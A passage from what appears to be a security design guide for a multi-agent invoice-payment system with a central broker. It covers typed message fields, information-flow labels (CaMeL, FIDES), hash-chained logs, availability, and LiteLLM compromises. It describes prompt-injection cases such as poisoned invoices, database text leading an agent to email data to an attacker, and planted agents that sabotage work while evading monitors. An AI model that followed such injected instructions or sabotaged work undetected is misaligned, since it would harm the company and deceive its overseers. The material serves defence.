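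The more important limit for the invoice system is that Google Cloud does not offer rules based on the details of A2A requests. The gateway can read the details of MCP requests, so a rule can depend on which tool an agent calls. Over A2A, a rule could allow the reviewer to reach the payment agent, but could not distinguish an order to pay from a question about an earlier payment. To make that distinction, the company would have to present the payment agent as an MCP server, as with XAccessPolicy, or connect its own authorization service to the gateway.

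The operator should test whichever product the company chooses by sending it calls it should refuse, both before relying on it and after every upgrade. The refused calls in the table of attempts are a good start. The tests should also include a token that names no recipient, since agentgateway used to accept one.

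## What the broker should inspect and record

A payment order can come from the right program with a valid token and still contain a false amount, so the broker has to examine the message itself. It can check the message's format first, then the labels that record where each value came from, and finally the meaning of any free text. Each check is less dependable than the one before. A format check is ordinary code and gives the same result every time. A label check is just as predictable, provided the data was labelled correctly. Free text needs a classifier, a program that sorts messages into harmless and suspicious, and it will sometimes flag harmless messages and miss suspicious ones.

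### Typed fields in place of prose

A fixed form for replies keeps the document reader from passing on a false claim, as it did in the poisoned-invoice case. Suppose the broker accepts only replies with these three fields:

| Field | Permitted values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The number of one of the company's 500 suppliers | 500 |
| Amount | 0.01 to 10,000.00 euros | 1,000,000 |
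| Date | One of the last 90 days | 90 |

The fields allow 500 × 1,000,000 × 90 = 45 billion different replies, or about 35 bits of information, while a comment of 200 letters and spaces can carry about 951 bits. More importantly, the planner can't treat a date or an amount as an instruction.

The supplier field holds a number because a name is free text, and a criminal could call his company "Approved by Finance". The broker must also refuse any reply with an extra field, because if it ignored the field and forwarded the message, the extra text would reach the planner. Error reports must use codes from a fixed list, such as "unreadable" or "password-protected", because Triedman and colleagues used false error messages written in prose to get agents to run hostile programs.

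A reply can satisfy all these rules and still be false. An invoice for 4,900 euros passes the format check even if the company ordered goods for 4,200. Comparing it with the order catches this only if the order fixes a price. If a supplier bills by the hour, an inflated amount below the limit could get through. The criminal could also name a different supplier, or put a new date on an invoice that the company has already paid.

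The reader can report the account number printed on the invoice as a fourth field, which the system uses only for comparison. If it differs from the supplier's record, the job stops and an employee phones the supplier.

### Verifiable Structured Transport

The fields also need a wrapper that specifies which rules the broker should apply. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes one called Verifiable Structured Transport, built for agents that search stock data for trading signals. Each message has three layers.

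| Layer | What it contains | In the document reader's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Message number, sender, receiver, place in the sequence, format version and who may read it | Reader to planner, invoice 1187, invoice format 3 |
| Body | The content, in the form that the format requires | Supplier 212, 4,200.00 euros, September 30 |
| Provenance | The source file, whether the content is observed or predicted, and whether the system accepted it | Original mail, observed, accepted |

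The gateway checks the envelope, then checks the body against the format specified in the envelope, and only then accepts the message. The gateway itself assigns the message number and sequence position. Each message has exactly one receiver, so a result meant for three agents becomes three messages, each with its own permissions.

One agent in this system predicts what advice others will receive, and its predictions must not influence the agents that judge results. The gateway therefore refuses any predicted message addressed to a judge. The invoice system could use the same kind of rule to keep a supplier's free text away from the payment agent.

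Li and colleagues found that the agents' predictions were equally accurate with the format and with a free-text channel carrying the same information. The format's benefit is that ordinary code can check messages and an investigator can reconstruct a run from the log. They have not stress-tested these properties, so a designer who adopts the format still has to test them against attacks.

### Labels that record where data came from

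An account number from a stranger's mail has the same format as one from the supplier's record. Information-flow control distinguishes them by attaching a label to each value and updating the labels as programs combine values. In the simplest scheme, this label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. A second label lists who may read the value. If purchasing and finance may read an order, and finance and the auditors may read bank details, only finance may read a message that contains both.

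Ordinary code can update labels step by step, but in a language model any part of the input may affect any part of the output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore concludes that the output must, for now, carry the combined labels of all the inputs. Once the planner has read one untrusted reply, everything it writes counts as untrusted, so a broker that refused untrusted requests would stop every invoice.

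CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.
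3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
4. The interpreter compares the labels with a policy before each tool call and allows or refuses the call.

According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the labels record a value's sources and its permitted readers. For an invoice, the plan might look like this:

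```python
mail = read_mail("1187")
claim = quarantined_model("Extract supplier, amount, date", mail)
order = find_open_order(claim.supplier, claim.amount)
pay(order.amount, order.supplier_account)
```

The sentence in grey type can't add a line to this plan, because the plan existed before any model read the mail. The labels are still necessary. CaMeL builds on an earlier design by Willison that had the two models but no labels. In that design, hostile text could lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the plan would send the data to that address. With labels, a plan that sent money to the account number in the mail would fail at the last line.

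Strict tracking would block even the plan above. The mail determines which order the program finds, so the order's amount and account also count as untrusted. The company needs an exception. For example, it could treat both values as trusted if ordinary code finds exactly one open order with that supplier and amount. Security researchers call such an exception an endorsement. Garby, Gordon and Sands argue in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that endorsements should be explicit in the program, so that a reviewer can find and examine them.

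CaMeL applies its policy only when the plan reaches a tool, which may be after several paid model calls. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before anything runs. Their program turns the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as a path that makes a payment without a prior review. It returns any such path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. Since the invoice company's jobs follow the same few steps each time, a person can write the plan once and have a colleague check it.

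### Tasks completed and lost under FIDES and CaMeL

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives the planning model more freedom. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if the result is less trusted than what the planner has read so far. The planner may open the variable, but its later requests count as untrusted, and the policy blocks any that could have serious consequences. FIDES can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains an invoice. The answer contains one bit of information, and a policy may allow the planner to act on it.

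Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In the attacks, a tool's result contains instructions that serve an attacker. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attack in the same environment, used GPT-4o and averaged five runs. A basic agent without checks carried out 152 attacks, and FIDES with checks carried out none. When nobody attacked, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

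| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES thus recovered only some of the tasks lost to the checks. With the reasoning model o1, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Paying a bill requires the same thing, so the invoice system can't do any work without its endorsement rule.

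The result of zero attacks also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its fields without knowing which ones an attacker will choose.

Later tests of CaMeL also found that it protects well against attacks but fails to complete many ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL's released code stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but did not stop every attack. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. The policies may not always be what stops the attacks, since *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks even with its policies off.

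Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build FIDES, object in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* to how such comparisons count lost tasks. The agents with labels had to finish without human approval, while the unprotected ones could take every action that a careful company would have a person approve first. When the researchers required approval for each consequential action that no policy check had cleared, the order reversed. With o3-mini, a basic agent finished 24.3 percent of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 59.1 percent for Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, which takes the policies into account when planning.

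Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data once, instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains ten harmless requests, the person answers one question instead of ten. The invoice company can do the same when a supplier really changes banks. An employee confirms the new account by phone and updates the record, and later invoices need no further approval.

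### Labels that get lost on the way

Labels protect a multi-model system only if they stay with the data as it passes from one agent to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the text as untrusted and kept to their plans. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as its user's instructions, and its plan included emailing the attacker.

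The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that every hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source has this vulnerability if users may ask for any sequence of tool calls, even when each agent is secure alone. Their remedy is to split each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of variables hidden from it. An interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's result and passes the labels along with the variables.

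The evaluation covered 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from zero for GPT-5.5 to 36.1 percent for GPT-4.1. CaMeL in each agent reduced the average to 0.2 percent, and separate channels reduced it to zero. This last reduction matters more than its size suggests because all the remaining successful attacks had used boundary laundering, and an attacker who knows of that gap would target it.

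On a second benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no data policies in these tests, so stricter rules could reduce completion further.

The broker can enforce this separation because every request between models passes through it. It can store the document reader's fields and give the planner only a reference, such as "fields of invoice 1187". The planner passes the reference to the reviewer, and the broker inserts the values and their labels. A poisoned invoice can't add a step to the plan, but it can still influence which of the planned steps happens next. For example, if the invoice is unreadable, the code writer has to convert it.

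Smaller leaks remain inside such systems. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a program can reveal a secret through an assignment it skips. An outer loop that retries blocked plans also leaks, since each refusal can reveal another bit. FIDES, by design, does not track secrets that affect only the order of tool calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the practical difficulty of deciding how finely to divide a model's input before labelling it. A supplier record, for example, may contain a trusted account number beside a note the supplier wrote.

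### Classifiers for the text that remains

These checks should leave little free text. In the invoice system, the remaining text might be the planner's description of an odd file and the reviewer's reasons for a rejection. A classifier can examine these messages, but like any model involved in permission decisions, it should only be able to add refusals.

Error rates depend heavily on the attack. In tests by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, monitors missed more than 97 percent of attacks made through altered tool servers, though the rate may differ for messages between models. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted agents that stayed in their roles while promoting inferior solutions or delaying the work with needless questions, and existing defences rarely caught them. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers defeated a combination of two trained defences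 every time and bypassed 12 others with similar ease.

False alarms matter as much as misses, because hostile messages are rare. Suppose the company processes 200 invoices a day, with ten messages each, and receives one hostile message every ten days. A classifier that catches 90 percent of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 200 false alarms every ten days. Employees who search 200 harmless messages for one attack will soon stop reading carefully. If only 20 messages a day contain free text, and the classifier checks only those, it would raise about two false alarms in the same period. The company should measure both rates on its own messages, including some that a tester has written to deceive the classifier.

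Even text that looks harmless to a person and to a classifier can carry hidden content.

Some systems let models exchange internal states, the long lists of numbers a model computes while processing text, instead of words. This can reduce the computation the receiving model has to do. The broker can check who sent a list and how long it is, but it can't check the content, because the numbers have no fixed meaning outside the models that use them and no field holds an amount or an account. Models in different trust zones should therefore exchange only text and typed fields.

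### What to write down about each call

The broker is also the natural place for the audit log, since it handles every call and applies every rule. For the reviewer's payment order, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number | Invoice 1187, call 5 | Which calls belong to the same job, and in what order |
| Caller and callee | Reviewer, payment agent | Which programs took part |
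| Delegation chain | Finance manager's grant, reviewer's token, payment agent's token | On whose authority the call happened |
| Policy version | Call map 31 | Which rules applied at the time |
| Decision | Allowed, rule 7 | Why the broker let the call through |
| Message hash | A 64-character code | Whether a stored message is the original |
| Cost | 4,000 tokens, 2 cents | What the call used |

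Each log entry should also include the time. The broker should log refused calls, because they are often the first sign of an attack. For a payment, it should write one entry before it forwards the order and another when the result arrives. If the broker crashes in between, the log still contains the order, and somebody can ask the bank what happened.

A message hash is a short code calculated from the whole message. Changing one character changes the code, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct a second message with the same code.

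### A chain of three entries

In Verifiable Structured Transport, the software only adds entries to the log and never edits one after accepting it. Li and colleagues do not claim that this would reveal tampering. Someone who controls the log's storage could change an entry without leaving any sign in the log.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry's hash covers its own content and the previous hash:

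*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, entry *i*).

As a toy example, suppose a two-digit number stands for each entry's content. The hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from zero.

| Entry | Content | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner calls reviewer | 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
| 2 | Reviewer orders payment of 4,200 euros | 17 | 7 × 42 + 17 = 311 | 11 |
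| 3 | Payment agent reports the transfer | 85 | 7 × 11 + 85 = 162 | 62 |

An attacker now changes the amount in entry 2 to 2,400 euros, and its number becomes 18. The hash of entry 2 should then be 12, because 7 × 42 + 18 = 312. The log still contains 11, so anyone who recalculates the chain notices the change. If the attacker corrects the 11 to 12, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 12 + 85 = 169, which gives 69 instead of 62.

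But an attacker who has taken over the broker can also correct entry 3, so that the log contains 42, 12 and 69 and every calculation is right. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a consistent log, only shorter. Only a copy of the number 62, stored where the attacker can't reach it, would expose either change. The broker should send its latest hash to storage in another cloud account, where it can add values but not replace them. If it does this every minute, an attacker can rewrite at most the last minute of entries unnoticed. For payments, the broker can send the hash before it forwards each order.

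The chain protects entries only after the broker has written them. A compromised broker can still log a false entry or make a call without logging it.

### Full text, hashes and encryption

If the log contains only hashes, an investigator can confirm that a saved copy of a message is genuine but can't recover a message that nobody kept. In the poisoned-invoice case, the investigator could tell from the hashes that the reader had sent a reply, but not what it claimed. Logging the full text solves this but creates a new target for attackers, because one store then holds every supplier's bank details.

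The company can keep the hashes in the log and the messages in a separate encrypted store for a limited time, such as 90 days. Deleting a message doesn't break the chain, since the chain covers only its hash. The log entries can remain for as long as the company must keep its payment records. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which is a reason not to keep every message that long.

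A plain hash doesn't hide a short message. The reader's three fields allow 45 billion possible replies, and one graphics processor can hash them all in under a minute to find the one that matches. The broker should therefore add a long random value to each message before hashing it, store that value with the full text, and delete the two together. Once they are deleted, nobody can recover the message from the hash by guessing.

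Mutual TLS protects each connection, but the broker decrypts what arrives and encrypts it again for the next connection. End-to-end encryption would keep the text from the broker, because only the receiving program would hold the key. This would stop a compromised broker from reading invoices, but it would also stop a working broker from checking them. The broker could still record who called whom, when, and how much data they sent, but not the typed fields, the labels or the amount. The receivers would have to do all the content checks, which would bring back the separate checks and logs of direct calls.

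A company that runs its own broker will usually gain more from the broker's checks than from hiding message text from it. It can encrypt the parts that no rule uses, such as the scanned invoice, and leave the amount and the supplier number readable. The sender signs the whole message, so nobody can attach the scan to different fields. If an outside firm runs the broker, encrypting everything makes more sense. The bank tool then has to check the amount and account itself, and the company needs a secure copy of the receivers' keys, or its investigators won't be able to read old messages.

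### Who reads the log

Ordinary code should read every entry as it arrives and raise an alert for a few events that almost never have an innocent cause. Alerts should go to someone who can't change the broker, because the log also records the actions of the broker's administrators.

| Event | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The document reader tries to call the payment agent | Hostile text in an invoice | Stop the job and examine the supplier's other mail |
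| The account on an invoice differs from the record | Fraud, or a real change of bank | Phone the supplier on the number already on file |
| The policy version changes without an approved request | Someone has altered the rules | Stop payments and restore the previous version |
| The log's latest hash differs from the outside copy | Someone has altered or deleted entries | Stop payments and save both copies |
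| The bank reports a transfer that is missing from the log | A payment bypassed the broker | Stop payments and replace the bank credential |

Less urgent signs, such as a model's costs rising from week to week, can wait for a weekly report. If a language model writes that report, it should receive only the typed fields and have no tools, because the messages may contain text from strangers.

An employee in accounts should compare the bank statement with the log every day. The bank keeps its record independently, so the comparison can reveal a missing payment even if an attacker controls both the broker and the log.

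## Keeping the broker from failing or being taken over

All seven permitted calls stop when the broker stops, because the design has closed every other route between the models. An attacker who controls the broker can stop those calls, read every invoice and approval, and falsify the log. Many brokers also hold the credentials for all the providers and tools behind them, and this one issues the tokens that permit payments. With direct calls, an attacker would have to break into several models to gain as much.

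Running several copies of the broker reduces the harm from a crash, but it gives an attacker more machines to try. The remedy for break-ins is instead to divide the broker's powers.

### What 99.9 percent availability means

A broker with 99.9 percent availability is down for 0.001 × 8,760 hours = 8.8 hours a year. If the company processes 200 invoices a day around the clock, this downtime delays about 73 of its 73,000 invoices a year. Suppliers who expect payment within 30 days won't notice, but the same outages would do more harm in a system that answers customers while they wait.

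The broker's outages add to those of other parts. Processing an invoice also requires the planner and the inference server. If each of the three is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works 0.999³ ≈ 99.7 percent of the time, which means about 26 hours of outage a year.

Running a second copy of the broker greatly reduces downtime if the two copies fail independently. If each is down 0.1 percent of the time, the probability that both are down at once is 0.001² = 0.000001. Availability is then 99.9999 percent, which leaves about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

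The assumption that the copies fail independently is doubtful. If a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from something they share, such as the call map or a fault in the code, both copies will be down together for 0.1 × 8.8 hours, or about 53 minutes a year. That is 100 times the 32 seconds expected if they failed independently. A third copy wouldn't help, because the shared causes would stop it at the same time.

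### The file that stopped Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for other companies' websites, had such a failure on November 18, 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). At 11:05 UTC, its engineers changed the permissions in a database to control access more finely. After the change, a query that supplied the data file for a bot-detection filter returned duplicate entries. The filter had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200. Cloudflare's systems distributed the file to every machine in the network, and the filter crashed on reading it.

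Core traffic failed from about 11:20 until 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Two independent copies, each available 99.9 percent of the time, would take about 360 years to accumulate three hours and ten minutes of both being down at once, which is how long core traffic failed.

The cause was hard to find. The query ran every five minutes, and at first only part of the database produced the bad file, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers initially suspected an attack.

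Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy at the time, and both read the same file. The new version returned errors. The old one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many people. In a broker, a wrong default value could be worse than a crash because it looks like a real answer. If the broker replaced an unreadable amount with zero, the order would pass the check against the 10,000-euro limit, so the broker has to refuse a call whenever it can't complete a check.

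Cloudflare plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add switches that turn off a feature everywhere. The invoice company can test each new call map on all 30 pairs in a copy of the system, then load it on one broker for an hour before the other receives it. A broker that can't read a new map should keep the previous one. Cloudflare has to distribute its bot data quickly because attackers change tactics, but the call map rarely changes, so an hour's delay does little harm. Revocations, however, should reach all copies of the broker at once. A faulty revocation list may stop legitimate calls, but it can't permit new ones.

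### Refusing calls or letting them through

When a check is unavailable, a broker can refuse the call (failing closed) or forward it unchecked (failing open). Failing open lets work continue but gives attackers a reason to crash the check. A single message that crashed the policy service could let calls through unchecked for all 30 pairs. If the broker fails closed, the same message stops payments and the company pays some suppliers late, which is easier to put right than a transfer to a criminal.

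A compromise is to let some calls continue on cached permissions, which are copies of earlier decisions, although an operator may be unable to withdraw them during an outage. Cloudflare Access, which checks users before they reach a company's applications, worked this way during the Cloudflare outage. People who had already logged in could keep working, but new logins failed and none of those users reached an application. Changes to the access rules also failed or spread very slowly, so a company that wanted to shut somebody out may have had to wait.

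In the invoice system, the effect of an outage depends on which part of the broker fails:

- If the forwarding service is down, no call can travel, because the network rules permit no other route.
- If the service that signs tokens is down, jobs that have already started can use their existing tokens for up to 180 seconds. No payment can go out, since each one needs a new token.
- If the service that publishes the call map and the revocation list is down, the forwarding service still has its last copies.

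Cached permissions matter only in the last case. The one-hour limit in this table is an assumption that a company should adjust to its own risks.

| Call | Longest use of a cached permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to document reader | 1 hour | The reader can only return fixed fields |
| Planner or reviewer to database model | 1 hour | The database model has read-only access |
| Planner to reviewer | 1 hour | An approval moves no money by itself |
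| Planner to code writer | None | The code writer runs programs that nobody has reviewed |
| Code writer to database model | None | The code writer opens strangers' files |
| Reviewer to payment agent | None | The company may be unable to reverse a transfer |

Suppose an operator discovers five minutes into the outage that the document reader is compromised. The reader can keep working for another 55 minutes, long enough to handle about eight invoices. The company pays none of them, because payment orders wait until the broker can check current permissions. The reviewer then examines each waiting invoice again in a new job, since the original deadline has passed.

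The broker should release waiting jobs a few at a time. After Cloudflare restored its configuration file, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed its customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30.

For emergencies, the company can keep the previous version of the broker ready to run. Cloudflare reduced the impact at 13:05 by switching two services to an older version of its proxy, which had the same fault but with milder effects. The emergency route should still include the checks, so the operator shouldn't open direct connections between the models. If a supplier needs money urgently, two employees can make the transfer through the bank's own website.

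### The LiteLLM package compromise

Most public evidence about takeovers comes from LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to more than 100 model providers. As with the invoice broker, every request and reply passes through it, and it can hold the keys for all the providers. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on, according to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026).

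On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and keys for logging in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that used LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious release also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

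The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain that LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, used Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. When attackers compromised Trivy, the build system ran the compromised copy. All build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing packages, so the scanner could read them. Pinning Trivy's version or running the scans in a separate environment might have prevented the theft. Dholakia and Jaff run the company behind LiteLLM, and they gave this explanation within days of the attack as their understanding at the time.

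PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's developers deleted them, replaced their own credentials, paused new releases and brought in Google's security firm Mandiant. On March 30, they published version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt release system that separates the steps. They told users of the malicious versions to treat every credential on the affected machines as stolen. The official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, was not affected because it installs only preset versions of its dependencies.

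### Flaws in the gateway's own code

Attackers can exploit a flaw in a genuine release without having to plant a malicious one. Dholakia and Jaffer reported in *Security Update* that affected versions of LiteLLM had a flaw in the step that checks a caller's key, which could let someone without a valid key access the gateway's database. In March, Dholakia and Jaff had written that their investigation had so far found no way to attack the gateway without logging in, but versions with this flaw had already been released. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw on April 19, and attackers began to exploit it about 36 hours after its disclosure, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* (2026).

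Shriki reports another flaw of this kind, in which LiteLLM's separate login check for MCP tools admitted callers with invalid credentials. Attackers have used this flaw as well. Some operators also left their gateways open through insecure settings. Of 3,074 gateways on the public internet, about 295 (9.6 percent) accepted the default master key or required no login.

The invoice company can keep strangers away from such flaws by not connecting its broker to the internet. It can't keep its models away from flaws that require an ordinary login, because all six need a valid credential for the broker. NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes one in LiteLLM that let anyone with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine through a feature for previewing a tool server before saving it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has confirmed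 attacks that use this flaw, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

Two other flaws let ordinary users give themselves more power. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), any logged-in user could change the gateway's settings and make it run their own code, because the function for changing settings did not check whether the caller was an administrator. Version 1.83.0 fixed this in March, but Palmer (2026) still reported a warning about it in October, in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*. Before version 1.83.10, users could also change their own role, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2600* (2026). If the invoice broker had either flaw, a compromised document reader could remove the rule that keeps it from calling the payment agent.

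Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows that a compromised gateway can also harm the agents that use it, by inserting tool calls into the replies it passes to them. These cases all involve one widely used product, so they do not show whether other gateways are safer.

### Dividing the broker's powers

| Defence | What it prevents or limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the policy editor from the forwarding service | The models can't reach the program that changes the rules | Two services to maintain, and a delay before changes take effect |
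| Keep signing keys in a separate service | A hijacked forwarding service can't create tokens alone | One more request per token, and no new jobs while the signer is down |
| Run one broker per trust zone | A break-in exposes one zone's messages and credentials | Three brokers to maintain, and four of the seven calls pass through two |
| Keep the code small | People can review and test all of it | Fewer features, so the company has to connect some services itself |
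| Pin dependencies to exact versions | A malicious new release doesn't install itself | Somebody has to install security fixes promptly |
| Require two people for policy changes | One stolen administrator account can't open a route | Slower changes, and two people who understand the rules |
| Store logs under another authority | An intruder in the broker can't erase earlier entries | A second account and administrator, and payments that stop if the log store is down |

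Separating the editor would have kept ordinary users from reaching LiteLLM's settings function, as long as the network also blocked them from connecting to the editor. In the invoice system, only the operators' machines need to connect to the editor. The editor sends finished call maps to the forwarding service, which has no function for changing them.

Moving the signing key achieves little unless the signer checks the forwarding service's requests itself. The signer can require the reviewer's own signature on each payment order and take the account number directly from the supplier's record. A hijacked forwarding service could then still read invoices, delay them or give the reviewer false amounts, but it couldn't send the money to a new account. The bank credential stays with the bank tool, so the broker never holds it.

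Separate brokers for each zone also lower availability for calls that pass through two of them. If each broker is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the route works 0.999² = 99.8 percent of the time, so it is down about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. A small company may do better with two brokers than three. One would handle ordinary calls, and the other, in the payment agent's account, would accept only payment orders. The second broker's code can be short enough for a colleague to read in a day, because it has only one task. In LiteLLM, by contrast, a preview function meant as a convenience for administrators put the whole machine at risk.

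Pinning helps against malicious releases but can leave known flaws in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later one. Version 1.82.6 contained no malicious code, but it had the flaw in the key check that attackers exploited a month later. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. Waiting a week would have avoided a malicious release that was available for 40 minutes, but it would have been too long for the April fix, because attacks began within 36 hours. The company should therefore delay routine updates but install fixes for serious flaws as soon as it has tested them.

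The two-person rule also needs an exception for withdrawing permissions, so that an operator who discovers a compromised model at night can cut it off without waking a colleague. Adding or restoring a permission still requires two people.

Logs under another authority, like the outside copy of the hash chain's latest value, protect only the entries written before the break-in.

### One policy on many instances

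A "single broker" can mean a single policy that many instances of the program enforce. The editor publishes each call map with a version number and the signatures of the two people who approved it. Every instance checks these signatures before it loads the map. The permissions stay in one table, however many instances enforce them. Brokers for separate zones can follow the same policy, and each may receive only the rows it needs.

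The instances need a common count of each invoice's invocations as well as common rules. If three instances count separately, an invoice with a limit of 12 invocations could use 36. One remedy is to send all calls for an invoice to the same instance. For example, the system can divide the invoice number by the number of instances and use the remainder to choose one. With three instances numbered from 0, calls for invoice 1187 always go to instance 2, because 1187 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. If that instance fails, another can continue the job only if it can read the counts from a shared store. Otherwise the job has to stop until an employee restarts it.

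Limits across invoices need a similar arrangement. The bucket for payment orders holds 20 permits and gains 30 per hour, so each of two instances can have a bucket that holds 10 and gains 15 per hour. This needs no shared store, but one instance may refuse orders while the other still has permits left.

Copied payment orders are the most serious problem. An attacker could record an order that went through one broker instance and send it to another, which has no record of the order's nonce. Every payment has to pass through the bank tool, so that tool should keep the list of used nonces.

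Policy changes don't reach all broker instances at the same time. If an operator withdraws a permission and one of three instances misses the update, callers may still be able to use the permission there. The operator should treat a withdrawal as complete only when every instance has confirmed it. An instance that loses contact with the editor should follow the limits for cached permissions, which rule out payments from the start.

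The operator can test these arrangements in a copy of the system:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Switch off one instance during a job | Another instance continues the job with the same counts, or the job stops |
| Publish a call map that is too large to load | All instances keep the previous map and raise an alert |
| Cut one instance off from the editor and order a payment through it | The instance refuses the order |
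| Send the same payment order through two instances | The bank tool makes one transfer |

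## Choosing between a broker, direct calls and a mixture

The broker now consists of several instances, a signing service, a policy editor and a log in another account, all of which need maintenance. Whether the broker is worth that work depends on what the models read, what they can do and who owns them. Authenticated direct calls need fewer components. Two mixed designs keep the rules in one place while the models exchange messages without a common intermediary.

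### Where a broker does best

A broker saves the most work when rules or code change. Suppose someone finds a fault in the code that checks tokens, like the one in older versions of agentgateway. With a broker, an operator updates and tests one program, but with direct calls the update has to be made in six programs, which may come from different suppliers. If each update has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent.

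Some rules also need information that no single receiver has. The limit of 12 invocations per invoice covers calls to all six models, but under direct calls each receiver can count only the calls it receives. The models would need to check a shared counter on every call, so the system would still depend on a common service.

The broker's log records all calls in a single sequence. With six separate logs, an investigator has to match entries from machines whose clocks may differ, and a compromised model can omit entries from its own log.

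### Where direct calls do best

Two models that call each other need two directed connections, one each way, and connecting both to a broker also takes two links. A broker therefore reduces the number of connections only when there are three or more models.

Direct calls also avoid relying on a broker, whose outage or compromise would affect every call. If the database model's checks fail, the other models can still work together. Messages can stay encrypted from sender to receiver, which matters when a hospital's agent sends a patient's record to a laboratory's agent. Large files travel once instead of twice because they don't pass through a broker.

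Direct calls are most useful between organisations with no common authority over them. Whoever runs a shared broker can read both sides' messages, refuse calls and alter the record of calls. Two competitors are unlikely to give each other that power, and a neutral firm would have to earn the trust of both.

The price is that every receiver needs its own correct and up-to-date checks.

### Central permission with direct messages

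A central service can grant permission and leave the messages to the agents. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built such a system for agents that run on people's own devices. Each owner registers an agent with a service called the Provider and states which other agents may contact it. If agent B wants to call agent A, the exchange works like this:

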